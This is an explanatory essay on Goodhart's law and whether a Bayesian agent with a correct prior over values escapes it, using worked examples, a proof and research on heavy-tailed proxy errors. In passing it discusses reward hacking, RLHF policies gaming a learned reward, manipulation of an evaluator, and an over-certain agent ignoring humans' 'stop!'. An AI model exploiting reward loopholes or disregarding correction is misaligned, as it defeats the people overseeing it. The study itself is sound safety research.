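# Whether maximizing expected utility under a correct value prior rules out Goodhart failure

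## What Goodhart failure means when an agent is uncertain about its goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure of something people care about tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Later writers have applied it so broadly that its meaning has perhaps become ambiguous, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

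*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an everyday example. A university department wants good research, which is hard to measure, so it counts publications. For a while, the number of publications and the quality of the research rise together. But time is limited, and the staff start to sacrifice whatever the count leaves out, such as originality, until they publish many variations on a single paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

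In this example, good research stands for the true values, meaning the function that scores outcomes as humans would want them scored, if there is one. The publication count is a proxy, which an agent can measure or compute in place of the true values. How much damage a proxy does depends on optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard the agent searches for actions that score well. A department that glances at its count once a year will do little harm with it, but an AI system that searches millions of plans for the highest score could do much more. Most of the literature on this question comes from people who worry about such systems.

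Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

- Regressional: a high score partly reflects noise, so a coach who recruits on height alone gets a worse basketball team than the general trend promised.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads to situations unlike the ones in which anyone saw it track the goal.
- Causal: the agent raises the proxy by a route that does nothing for the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
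- Adversarial: somebody with other goals games the proxy, as in the (possibly invented) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects to grouping the regressional type with the others because it does not feel like something the original law was about. The list does not specify how bad the result is, which matters a good deal when an agent is uncertain about its goal.

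### An agent with several value hypotheses

An agent can assign probabilities to several value hypotheses, each a candidate for the true values, instead of committing to one proxy. Its starting probabilities are its prior. It also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of the evidence the agent later sees, such as a person's approval or a shouted warning. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

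Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about its goal, A and B. It shows someone a small version of a plan, and the person approves. If approval has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, then by Bayes' rule the agent now assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. It must then choose between Hold, which leaves things as they are, and Build, which carries out the plan at full scale.

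| Action | Worth under A (probability 0.9) | Worth under B (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build | 10 | −50 | 4 |

The expected value of an action, here its posterior mean, is its average value across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For Hold this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. For Build it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest expected value, so it chooses Build. It would do so as long as the probability of B was below 0.15, where the two actions tie.

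The agent behaves here exactly as if it had a single utility function that gave Build 4 and Hold 1. That function, the average of all the hypotheses, is the mixture. The values in the table also depend on Build having the effects the agent expects. Beliefs about effects make up the agent's world model, which can be wrong even when its beliefs about values are right.

### Three things people call Goodhart failure

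One of them is predictable disappointment: the chosen action is worth less, on average, than the agent estimated. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the phrase in *Robust Delegation* (2018), part of a series on agent theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A cruder agent might take the likelier hypothesis, A, as its proxy and ignore B. It would expect 10 from Build but, if the odds in the table are right, get 4 on average, which is 6 less than it expected. Yet it would choose the same action as the careful agent, so its mistake would not yet have reduced the value it gets.

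An inflated estimate can matter even if it doesn't change which option the agent chooses, because the agent may have to decide whether to pay to keep some options open. Demski (2019) made this point in part of his reply to a commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* who asked roughly whether such an estimate matters. Suppose keeping Build available costs 5. The crude agent pays, since it believes Build is better than Hold by 9. On average it ends up with 4 − 5 = −1, whereas Hold would have given it 1.

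That is an avoidable loss, because another choice made from the same information would have done better on average. Avoidable loss can also occur without a fee. If Build were worth −150 under B, its expected value would be 9 − 15 = −6, and the careful agent would hold. The crude agent would still build, and would do 7 worse on average than the careful agent.

The words "from the same information" matter because other measures of loss leave them out. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best achievable true utility and what maximizing the proxy yields, and actual proxy loss as the gap between the status quo and what maximizing the proxy yields. With the original numbers, if Hold is the status quo and B turns out to be true, Build falls 51 short on both of Neth's measures. But the avoidable loss is zero, since nothing the agent knew favored Hold. Philosophers and economists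 would say that the choice was right ex ante, judged by what the agent knew, and wrong ex post, judged by what turned out to be true.

Most people, though, fear a catastrophic outcome, one that is extremely bad under the true values whatever anyone expected. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose counting performance as catastrophic when it drops below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is the best policy an agent could follow knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. They give the example of an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's, and would probably rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They add that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits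 a loophole in its objective, are benign. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) instead grades severity by how the goal's expected value changes as the proxy climbs. In the weak case it stays short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls.

In the Hold/Build example, an agent with correct beliefs that builds will meet the catastrophe, valued at −50, one time in ten. On average, its estimate of 4 is accurate and no other choice would do better, so it suffers neither predictable disappointment nor avoidable loss. One could fairly call the catastrophe bad luck rather than Goodhart failure, though that distinction may not comfort the people harmed.

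### The argument and its four premises

A group at AI Safety Camp, a program that forms small research teams, put the case for the Bayesian agent plainly in *AISC team report* (2023). If the agent has the ideal probability distribution over utility functions, maximizing expected utility is optimal, and it anticipates whatever overestimate the proxy would have caused. The chosen action "might still turn out to perform poorly", but the agent could not have picked a better one with what it knew. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

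1. The agent's beliefs about values are correct: its hypotheses, prior and likelihood match what they are meant to describe.
2. The agent computes the posterior and the expected values exactly.
3. The agent's predictions of what each action will cause are correct.
4. Expected value is the right standard for judging a choice.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to rule out predictable disappointment, and the next section gives a short proof. They also guarantee that no other choice has a higher average utility. Under premise 4, average utility is what matters, so no other choice is better.

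Each premise can fail without the others. Suppose B deserves a probability of 0.2. Build is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, which is 3 less than Hold, but the agent still values it at 4. The same error could come from a bad prior (premise 1) or from a good prior and a shortcut in the updating that left B at 0.1 (premise 2). Now suppose the agent's beliefs about values are correct, but Build carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that the agent has not foreseen and that is worth −50 under both hypotheses. Premise 3 then fails, because the true expected value of Build is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−50) = −1.4 and the agent should have chosen Hold. Premise 4 fails if no gain of this size justifies a 10% chance of −50. Somebody who thinks so will reject Build even if every figure in the table is correct.

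### Who disputes what

Few people in this debate dispute that the conclusion follows from the premises. Demski, who doubts the Bayesian remedy, grants that maximizing the expectation is "the objectively best strategy" if the true utility function is drawn from the agent's distribution and that distribution covers everything that can count as evidence. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the remedy, replied that he fully agreed on the need for realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. They differ mainly over how close an agent can get to satisfying premise 1 and how much the remaining gap matters.

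Armstrong argues from a worked example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). Humans care about 5 known variables and 100 from another set of 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, with diminishing returns. For example, spending 200 on a variable raises it to about 14. An agent told to maximize the average of the 5 known variables spends 200 on each and ignores the rest, which is an ordinary Goodhart failure.

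Armstrong then includes more of what the designers know. He makes the target the average of all 105 variables that humans care about, and the agent maximizes its expected value. The agent now puts resources into the unknown variables too, though fewer than into the known ones, since each unknown variable has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. It puts almost none into a few "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as many resources to raise.

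That still seems wrong to him, because human values are fragile and losing one important thing can spoil the rest. So he makes the target the *minimum* of the 105. If only a few variables are stiff, the agent gambles that humans care about none of them. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that humans care about at least one is above 98%, and the agent looks after all 1,005 variables.

Armstrong's model demonstrates well what expected utility can do with the right inputs, but he supplied them. The agent starts with a complete list of candidate variables, knows how many of them count, and has been told that the worst-off one decides the score. Armstrong says that drawing up such a list is a challenge, and he conceded to a commenter that the model does not really handle adversaries or values that change over time. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he repeats that the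 problem will always remain if the designers miss some of the key variables. He also defends premise 4 in that post. If someone has a good reason to prefer a more cautious rule, such as maximizing the worst case over all hypotheses, Armstrong would treat that reason as knowledge and build it into the mixture.

Demski has moved the other way. In *Robust Delegation*, he and Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes!"), but warned that Bayesian estimates are often intractable and deserve trust only under realizability. A year later he withdrew the claim, arguing in part that a mixture of not-quite-right utility functions is also not quite right.

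Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when a powerful agent optimizes a proxy. In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, he points out that the Bayesian correction assumes a perfect prior, and that a wide enough search will find whatever flaws the prior has. He also thinks an agent can stop being uncertain too early. Designers have to define "human values" formally, and a clever agent may eventually learn everything about that definition. If the definition is slightly wrong and is best satisfied by feeding people heroin, the agent will by then be sure of its goal and will no longer treat their shouts of "stop!" as evidence about it.

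## Why a correct posterior leaves no predictable disappointment

Half of the name "Goodhart's curse" comes from the optimizer's curse, an older idea in decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) addresses cases like that of a firm that pays for a study of several investments, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then earns less than the estimate. It shows that the firm should expect this shortfall even if the study isn't biased toward any option. It also proposes a Bayesian remedy, and the case for an agent with value hypotheses rests on the same mathematics.

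### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm has three options, all truly worth 0. It estimates the value of each separately, with a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the firm picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so on average the firm expects 0.85 more than it gets.

The gap widens as the firm looks at more options, but slowly, at least when the errors are normal. It is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Russell and Norvig put it at about 2 for thirty, in a textbook passage that appears in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

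The general proof compares the pick, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and the pick's true value is at most the best option's. So the pick's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the pick's averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the firm never picks wrongly.

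The gap is largest when all the options are worth the same, because only error then separates their estimates. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the gap falls to 0.54, and the firm picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation mistake that had made the original paper's figures too small (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example).

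Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field, which all depend on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but the error doesn't make any option look better than the others. In the extreme case, where two equally good options always have the same error, picking the higher estimate produces no disappointment on average.

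Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that this does not mean the firm chose badly. When all three options are worth 0, the firm is predictably disappointed, but no other option would have been better.

An example on Arbital's page shows that the curse can also lead an agent to choose worse options. Yudkowsky imagines ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of 100. On average, the highest estimate will be about 12 among the good options and about 96 among the bad ones. An agent that takes the estimates at face value will choose a bad option roughly nine times in ten. On average, it will expect nearly 100 and get about −17. It could have got 10 if it had known which estimates were noisy.

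### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to treat the estimates as evidence about the true values. The agent needs a prior over the true values and a likelihood describing how far estimates tend to be from them. It then computes the posterior mean of each option's value and picks the option with the highest one.

Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an agent gets one reading of an option's value with normally distributed noise. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the reading, each weighted by one divided by its variance. Here that equals the reading divided by one plus the noise variance. A reading of 3 with noise variance 1 gives a posterior mean of 3/2 = 1.5. A reading of 6 with noise variance 9 gives only 6/10 = 0.6, because the reading has a ninth of the prior's weight.

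| Reading | Noise variance | Weight of the reading | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 1/9 | 0.6 |

The ranking has reversed. An agent that took the readings at face value would choose the option with the reading of 6, expecting 6 but getting 0.6 on average, when it could have had 1.5.

If all the readings are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Take three options with true values drawn from this prior and noise variance 1. The highest reading averages 1.20, and the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average. A Bayesian agent picks the same option as a naive one but estimates its value at half the reading, so on average it expects 0.60 too. The lower estimate can still change its choice if a fourth option is known to be worth 2. The naive agent will prefer an option with a reading of 3, but the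 Bayesian agent will estimate that option at 1.5 and take the fourth.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box gives its exact contents, 50 coins. The label on each of the other nine gives the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. All nine hold 45 coins, but the highest label reads 60 because that box had the luckiest rolls. Someone who chooses the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the first box.

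An agent that knows enough also avoids predictable disappointment with Yudkowsky's ten options. Suppose it knows that each option is worth either 10 or −20, with even odds, and it knows how noisy each estimate is. An estimate of 96 from the noisy group is only slightly more likely if the true value is 10 than if it is −20, so the posterior mean is about −3. An estimate of 12 from the precise group makes −20 very unlikely, so the posterior mean is about 10. The agent therefore picks an option from the precise group and can expect to get about what it predicted.

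### The proof

The agent still picks the highest of several estimates, all of which may contain errors, so it may not be obvious why the correction removes the curse.

Posterior means are correct on average across options with the same reading, though not across repeated readings of one option. Suppose the prior on value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and readings have normal noise with variance 1. If an option is truly worth 2, repeated readings of it average 2, so they are unbiased in the ordinary sense, while the posterior means average 1 and are therefore biased. But among all the options that produced a reading of 3, the average true worth is 1.5, which is their posterior mean. The agent chooses by looking at readings and never sees the true values, so its choice does not make the posterior mean wrong on average.

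Let D be all the data the agent has, V(a) the true value of action a, and m(a, D) the posterior mean of V(a) given D. The agent picks the action with the highest m(a, D).

1. Fix the data at some particular value d. The agent's pick is now fixed too, because the data determine it. It is one definite action, and only its true value remains uncertain.
2. The average true value of a definite action, given d, is its posterior mean by definition. So the pick is worth m(pick, d) on average, which is the agent's own estimate of it.
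3. This holds for every d, so it also holds on average over all the data the agent might have seen. The estimate and the true value of the pick have the same average, and predictable disappointment is zero.

No other rule for choosing an action from the same data does better on average, which rules out avoidable loss. By steps 1 and 2, the action another rule selects at d is worth its own posterior mean on average. That can't exceed the posterior mean of the agent's pick, which is the highest at d. This holds at every d, so it also holds on average over d. Randomizing doesn't help, since a mixture of actions is worth no more than the best of them.

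We can check this by hand in the Hold/Build example. The agent starts with even odds on A and B, hears one yes-or-no answer about the plan, and then chooses one of two actions, so there are only four rules for choosing an action from the answer.

| Rule | Average worth if A is true | Average worth if B is true | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build after a yes, Hold after a no | 9.1 | −4.1 | 2.5 |
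| Always Hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Build | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| Hold after a yes, Build after a no | 1.9 | −44.9 | −21.5 |

The Bayesian agent follows the rule in the top row. It estimates the value of its choice at 4 after a yes and 1 after a no. Each answer comes half the time, so its estimate also averages 2.5.

The agent's disappointment is zero only when averaged over both hypotheses. If B is true, the agent expects 1.3 on average and gets −4.1. If A is true, it expects 3.7 on average and gets 9.1. The shortfall and the windfall are both 5.4, and they cancel because the hypotheses are equally likely.

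### Honest estimates and good choices are different things

The proof rules out predictable disappointment for any agent that reports the posterior mean of whatever it picks. Even an agent that picked the worst action would get, on average, the poor result it expected. The crude agent in the Hold/Build example, by contrast, made a good choice but overestimated its value.

A routine practice in statistics also separates the two. Suppose an agent has two independent readings of every option. It picks the option with the highest first reading, then uses the second reading as its estimate. Since the second reading played no part in the choice, its errors still average zero for the chosen option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this and points out the drawback that the agent has chosen with only part of its information. It could have chosen better by using both readings.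 The same article notes that Smith and Winkler do not explicitly address whether their remedy improves decisions, and gives a version of the avoidable-loss argument above.

The *AISC team report* applies the result about honest estimates to Goodhart's law. Here the data D is an entire proxy utility function, equal to the true one plus an error that averages zero for each action. Because of the optimizer's curse, the proxy overstates the value of the action that maximizes it. The expected true value given the proxy does not overstate the value of its own best action, so the agent can maximize it and still rely on it as a guide.

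### Errors with heavy tails

A higher reading does not always mean a higher posterior mean, though it did in the normal examples when the noise stayed the same. Suppose again that true values have mean 0 and variance 1 and that a gauge reads them with noise variance 1, but that one time in a hundred the gauge fails and shows a random number between −100 and 100, unrelated to the option. The posterior mean now depends on how likely it is, given the reading, that the gauge has failed.

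| Reading | Probability that the gauge has failed | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 8% | 2.29 |
| 6 | 59% | 1.22 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

A working gauge almost never shows 10, so a reading of 10 almost certainly comes from a failure, and the agent's estimate returns to its prior mean of 0. The agent therefore prefers an option with a reading of 5 to one with a reading of 10. An agent that believed the gauge never failed would value an option with a reading of 10 at 5.

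Such errors differ in their tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has light tails. If a normal quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is under 1%. Heavy tails thin out more slowly than any exponential decay. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, for instance, a quantity that exceeds 4 has about an even chance of exceeding 5.

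In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) study a proxy that equals the true value plus an independent error. When both parts are normal, a very high score usually contains a moderate amount of each, because a huge amount of either would be too improbable. When both have heavy tails, a very high score usually contains a huge amount of one and very little of the other. Roughly, they prove that if the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value among options scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so selecting very hard on the proxy does no better than picking at random. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true values have no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

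The *AISC team report* shows the rise and fall in several simulated cases. In one, each action's error is normally distributed with its own randomly drawn standard deviation, so a few actions have very noisy scores. The average true value peaks at a moderate score and falls back toward the prior mean at high scores. The graphs looked much alike whether true values were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 or followed a bell curve.

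In another case, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 most likely means a true value near 0.4 and almost no error, while a score of 0.6 most likely means a true value near −0.4 and an error near 1. So a slightly higher score can indicate a much lower true value, in the middle of the range as well as at the extremes.

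El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask the related question of whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the options that score highest. They use "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the goal rises with the proxy and then levels off. If the errors instead follow a power law (tails like the 1/x³ example), the goal rises, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection. This drop occurs even in the case they plot, where the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's and the overall correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.99999.

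How hard one has to select on a proxy before it does harm varies a lot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with power-law errors and an overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, picking from anything narrower than about the top 14% can do harm. When the goal also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, harm starts only at around the top one in four million in the case they plot. When the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the proxy becomes a better guide the harder one selects.

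*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model, hoping to keep the training from exploiting errors in the reward. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows arbitrarily high true utility, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

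All of these failures happen to agents that maximize the proxy itself. A Bayesian agent that knows the error's distribution can work out the average true value at each score, and it picks the action whose score has the highest average. In the rollercoaster example, it would take the 0.4 over the 0.6. So heavy tails are not a counterexample to the proof, although they show how much the agent has to know. An agent that allows for a failed gauge and one that doesn't will agree closely on ordinary readings and differ substantially only at the extremes, where a wide search is most likely to take them.

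The assumption that value and error are independent is the weakest part of these models, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledge. Elaborate plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so value and error probably vary together. A reviewer of their post argued that in the Goodhart failures people usually worry about, the proxy stops working in unfamiliar situations. For example, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but fail to judge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect that kind of error to behave like independent noise at all.

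Thomas and Kwa show that when a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit. The proof for the Bayesian agent doesn't assume independence, so it covers this case too. But the agent must know how the error and the goal depend on each other, which is harder to learn than the size of a typical error.

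### What the proof assumes

Every average in the proof is taken over the agent's own probabilities. The algebra works for any prior, so an agent can always derive that it won't be disappointed on average. For that to be true in the world, the true values have to occur as often as the prior implies, and the evidence as often as the likelihood implies. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* identifies a "sleight-of-hand" here, because the agent chooses using an average over its own probabilities, but its average result depends on the actual frequencies.

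Smith and Winkler's example of three options, each worth exactly 0, shows how a wrong prior leaves predictable disappointment. An agent whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1 halves its readings, so on average it expects about 0.42 from the option it picks and gets 0. This is half the disappointment it would face if it took the readings at face value.

An agent with a very flat prior barely shrinks the readings, so it behaves almost exactly like the naive firm. It still faces no predictable disappointment if the true values really do come from such a wide distribution. The values will then usually lie far apart, as with the options worth −3, 0 and 3, so the agent will seldom pick wrongly. In practice, people tend to use priors flatter than the true distribution because they are unsure, and some of the curse remains. Smith and Winkler suggest using the estimates themselves to help set the prior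 mean, a method that statisticians call hierarchical modeling. Gelman and two colleagues independently reached a similar remedy in 2007.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that the Bayesian solution works but asks where the probability distributions come from. For investments or oil wells, one can look at how past projects turned out. Human values have no such track record, and it isn't obvious what a correct frequency would mean for them. Demski's worry about realizability in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* applies here too, because the proof doesn't cover cases where the agent gives the truth no probability.

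The agent must also compute the posterior means exactly. Exact posterior means already account for everything in the data, so correcting them again would leave them unchanged. Approximate means contain new errors, and an agent that picks the highest will tend to pick an overestimate, an effect the AI Safety Camp team calls a second level of Goodhart's law. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, which must suffer from the same problem, but this is true only when the means are approximate.

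The data must include whatever influences the choice. Suppose a salesman takes three readings of an option and shows the agent only the highest. If the agent treats it as a single ordinary reading, its posterior mean will be too high. The proof still works if the agent's likelihood accounts for this selection, but for that the agent has to know or suspect that the salesman is selecting. The same applies to plans that other people or programs have chosen because they will look good to the agent.

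The proof also requires a correct world model and finite posterior means. With some heavy-tailed distributions of true value, these means are infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use them to rank its options.

The claim that "no other rule does better" is only about averages. In the Hold/Build table, always holding averages 1.5 less than building after a yes, but it never ends at −50, which building after a yes does in one case out of twenty.

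## How the best action in expectation can be catastrophic under the true values

In the Hold/Build example, the agent chooses Build, which is correct given what it knows, and one time in ten the result is −50. The proof doesn't limit how often such outcomes occur or how bad they can be. To see what does limit them, assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, that it computes with them exactly, and that somebody has already put the value hypotheses on a common scale, which is itself a hard problem.

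### How much risk the agent accepts

Suppose that no action can reach an outcome worth more than M, that a safe option is worth s for certain, and that a catastrophe is worth −L. Consider a risky action that leads to catastrophe with probability p. When it avoids catastrophe it yields at most M, so its expected value is at most (1 − p)M − pL. The agent will prefer it to the safe option only if

(1 − p)M − pL ≥ s, which rearranges to p ≤ (M − s) / (M + L).

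With M = 10, s = 1 and L = 50, Build and Hold tie at the limit, which is 9/60 = 0.15. An action that usually yields less than M has a lower limit.

The limit depends on how the possible gain over the safe option, M − s, compares with the possible fall, s + L. If the safe option is worth 1, it varies like this:

| Best attainable value (M) | Loss in a catastrophe (L) | Highest probability of catastrophe the agent accepts |
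|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

So an agent that is almost sure of disaster may still go ahead. If Build were worth 1,000 under A, and A had a probability of 0.06, Build's expected value would be 60 − 47 = 13. The agent would build, with a 0.94 probability of getting −50. The limit on the probability of disaster is low only if the catastrophe is much worse than the best success is good, and more capable agents can probably achieve better successes.

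Some serious proposals also imply high limits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes from a series of models that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Scoring outcomes in years of life, with death at zero, shows roughly how such a result arises. If the safe option gives someone 40 more years and success gives 1,000, the limit is 960/1,000 = 0.96. Bostrom's own models are more elaborate, and some of them value each extra year less than the one before.

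A designer can also use the formula to build an agent that accepts little risk. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose beliefs allow for rewards as low as 1 − 1/δ, where δ is a small number that the designer picks. If δ is 0.01, the agent thinks its reward could be as low as −99. Putting M = 1 and L = 1/δ − 1 into the formula gives a limit of (1 − s)δ, so the agent never accepts more than a 1% chance of that worst reward. The agent can also hand control to a mentor's policy. The agent is cautious because of a belief about rewards that its designer knows is false, so the design gives up the correct prior that the Bayesian argument requires.

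### More options

Now suppose the agent searches further and finds a third action, "Build bigger".

| Action | Worth under A (probability 0.9) | Worth under B (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Build bigger | 30 | −200 | 7 |

The agent switches to Build bigger, which raises its expected value from 4 to 7 and its loss if B is true from 50 to 200.

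Finding another action can never lower the expected value of the agent's choice, because the agent can ignore it. If Build bigger were worth only 20 under A, its expected value would be 18 − 20 = −2, and the agent would stay with Build. But the agent compares only expected values, so it may switch to an action that is much worse under B. Suppose it can carry out the plan at any size, and a plan x times as big as Build is worth 10x under A and −50x under B. The expected value is 4x, so the agent chooses the biggest plan it can. A plan ten times as big as Build has an expected value of 40 but is worth −500 under B.

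A wider search can also improve the outcome in the bad case. The agent might find a careful version of the plan worth 9 under A and 0 under B, for an expected value of 8.1. It would choose that version and avoid the disaster. If the careful version were worth only 7 under A, however, its expected value would be 6.3 and the agent would choose Build bigger instead.

The case of an agent with a fixed, misspecified objective is different. Marklund and colleagues argue that such an agent is dangerous because it is competent. In their example of software that manages an electricity grid, a coding agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. They prove that, under their conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. For a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs, removing options cannot raise the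 average, and the only possible benefit is a smaller loss in the bad case.

### How an agent trades a hypothesis away

Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the probability of a hypothesis sets the rate at which an agent trades value under that hypothesis for value under another, but doesn't determine how much of either will be left at the end. So an uncertain agent won't necessarily hedge by giving a hypothesis with a probability of 10% something like 10% of its effort.

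In the Hold/Build example, one point under A counts as much as nine points under B. Moving from Hold to Build gains 9 under A and loses 51 under B, which is 5.7 points lost for each point gained. Moving from Build to Build bigger gains 20 and loses 150, or 7.5 for each point. Both ratios are below nine, so the agent makes both moves. The threshold stays at nine however much the agent has already lost under B, so it can keep accepting such losses until there is nothing left to lose under B.

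In Demski's "first-pass analysis", the true hypothesis must have a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent avoids the worst action under the true values. We can derive this by scoring the available actions under each hypothesis from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let w be the probability of the true hypothesis. In the worst case, one action scores 1 under the true hypothesis and 0 under every other, while another scores 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others. Their expected values are w and 1 − w, so if w is below one half, the agent takes the action that scores 0 under the true hypothesis.

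The action with the highest expected utility can be catastrophic under the true values even if those values are the most probable single hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. If one action has utility 1 under all seven others and 0 under the true one, and a second action has the reverse, the first has an expected utility of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

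Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the prior gives the true values a probability w above one half. The agent's choice must then score above 0 under the true values. Some action scores 1 under the true values, so its expected value is at least w. An action that scores t under them has an expected value of at most wt + (1 − w). The agent would choose it only if this bound were at least w, so t must be at least 2 − 1/w. The chosen action therefore gets at least a third of the best possible score under the true values when w is 0.6, and at least 89% when w is 0.9.

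The figure of one half depends on every hypothesis having the same range of scores. When Build was worth 1,000 under A, the agent sacrificed value under B even though B had a probability of 0.94, because about twenty times as much was at stake under A.

The worst case won't arise if there is a good enough compromise. If some action scores c under every hypothesis, the agent prefers it to abandoning the true hypothesis when c is greater than 1 − w. If the true hypothesis has probability 0.1, the compromise must therefore give more than 90% of the best score. Demski discusses an agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be paperclips or staples. If it can make "stapleclips", which count as both, it will do so when a stapleclip takes less than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple. If a stapleclip takes more, the agent will gamble by filling the universe with one product, which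 scores nothing under the other hypothesis.

### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong replied that the one-half argument holds only if the true values are roughly linear in resources, so that each extra unit of resources adds about the same value. If human values are fragile, as he believes, keeping a little of each important thing adds a lot of value, and an agent that knows this will give up other things to do it.

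The effect is easy to calculate when an agent splits a budget between two things, one that matters under the true values and one that matters under a single rival hypothesis about values.

| How value depends on resources | Share for the truth if its probability is 0.1 | Share if its probability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | 1.2% | 16% |
| Logarithm | 10% | 30% |

With square-root returns, the agent always gives the true values some share, though it may be very small. A share of 1.2% still produces 11% of the best possible value under the true values. With logarithmic returns, value falls without limit as the share approaches zero, and each hypothesis gets a share equal to its probability, as someone hoping for a hedge would expect. Demski points out that an agent could also avoid leaving any hypothesis with zero value by maximizing the product of the hypotheses'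 values, each raised to the power of its probability, but that replaces expected value with another rule.

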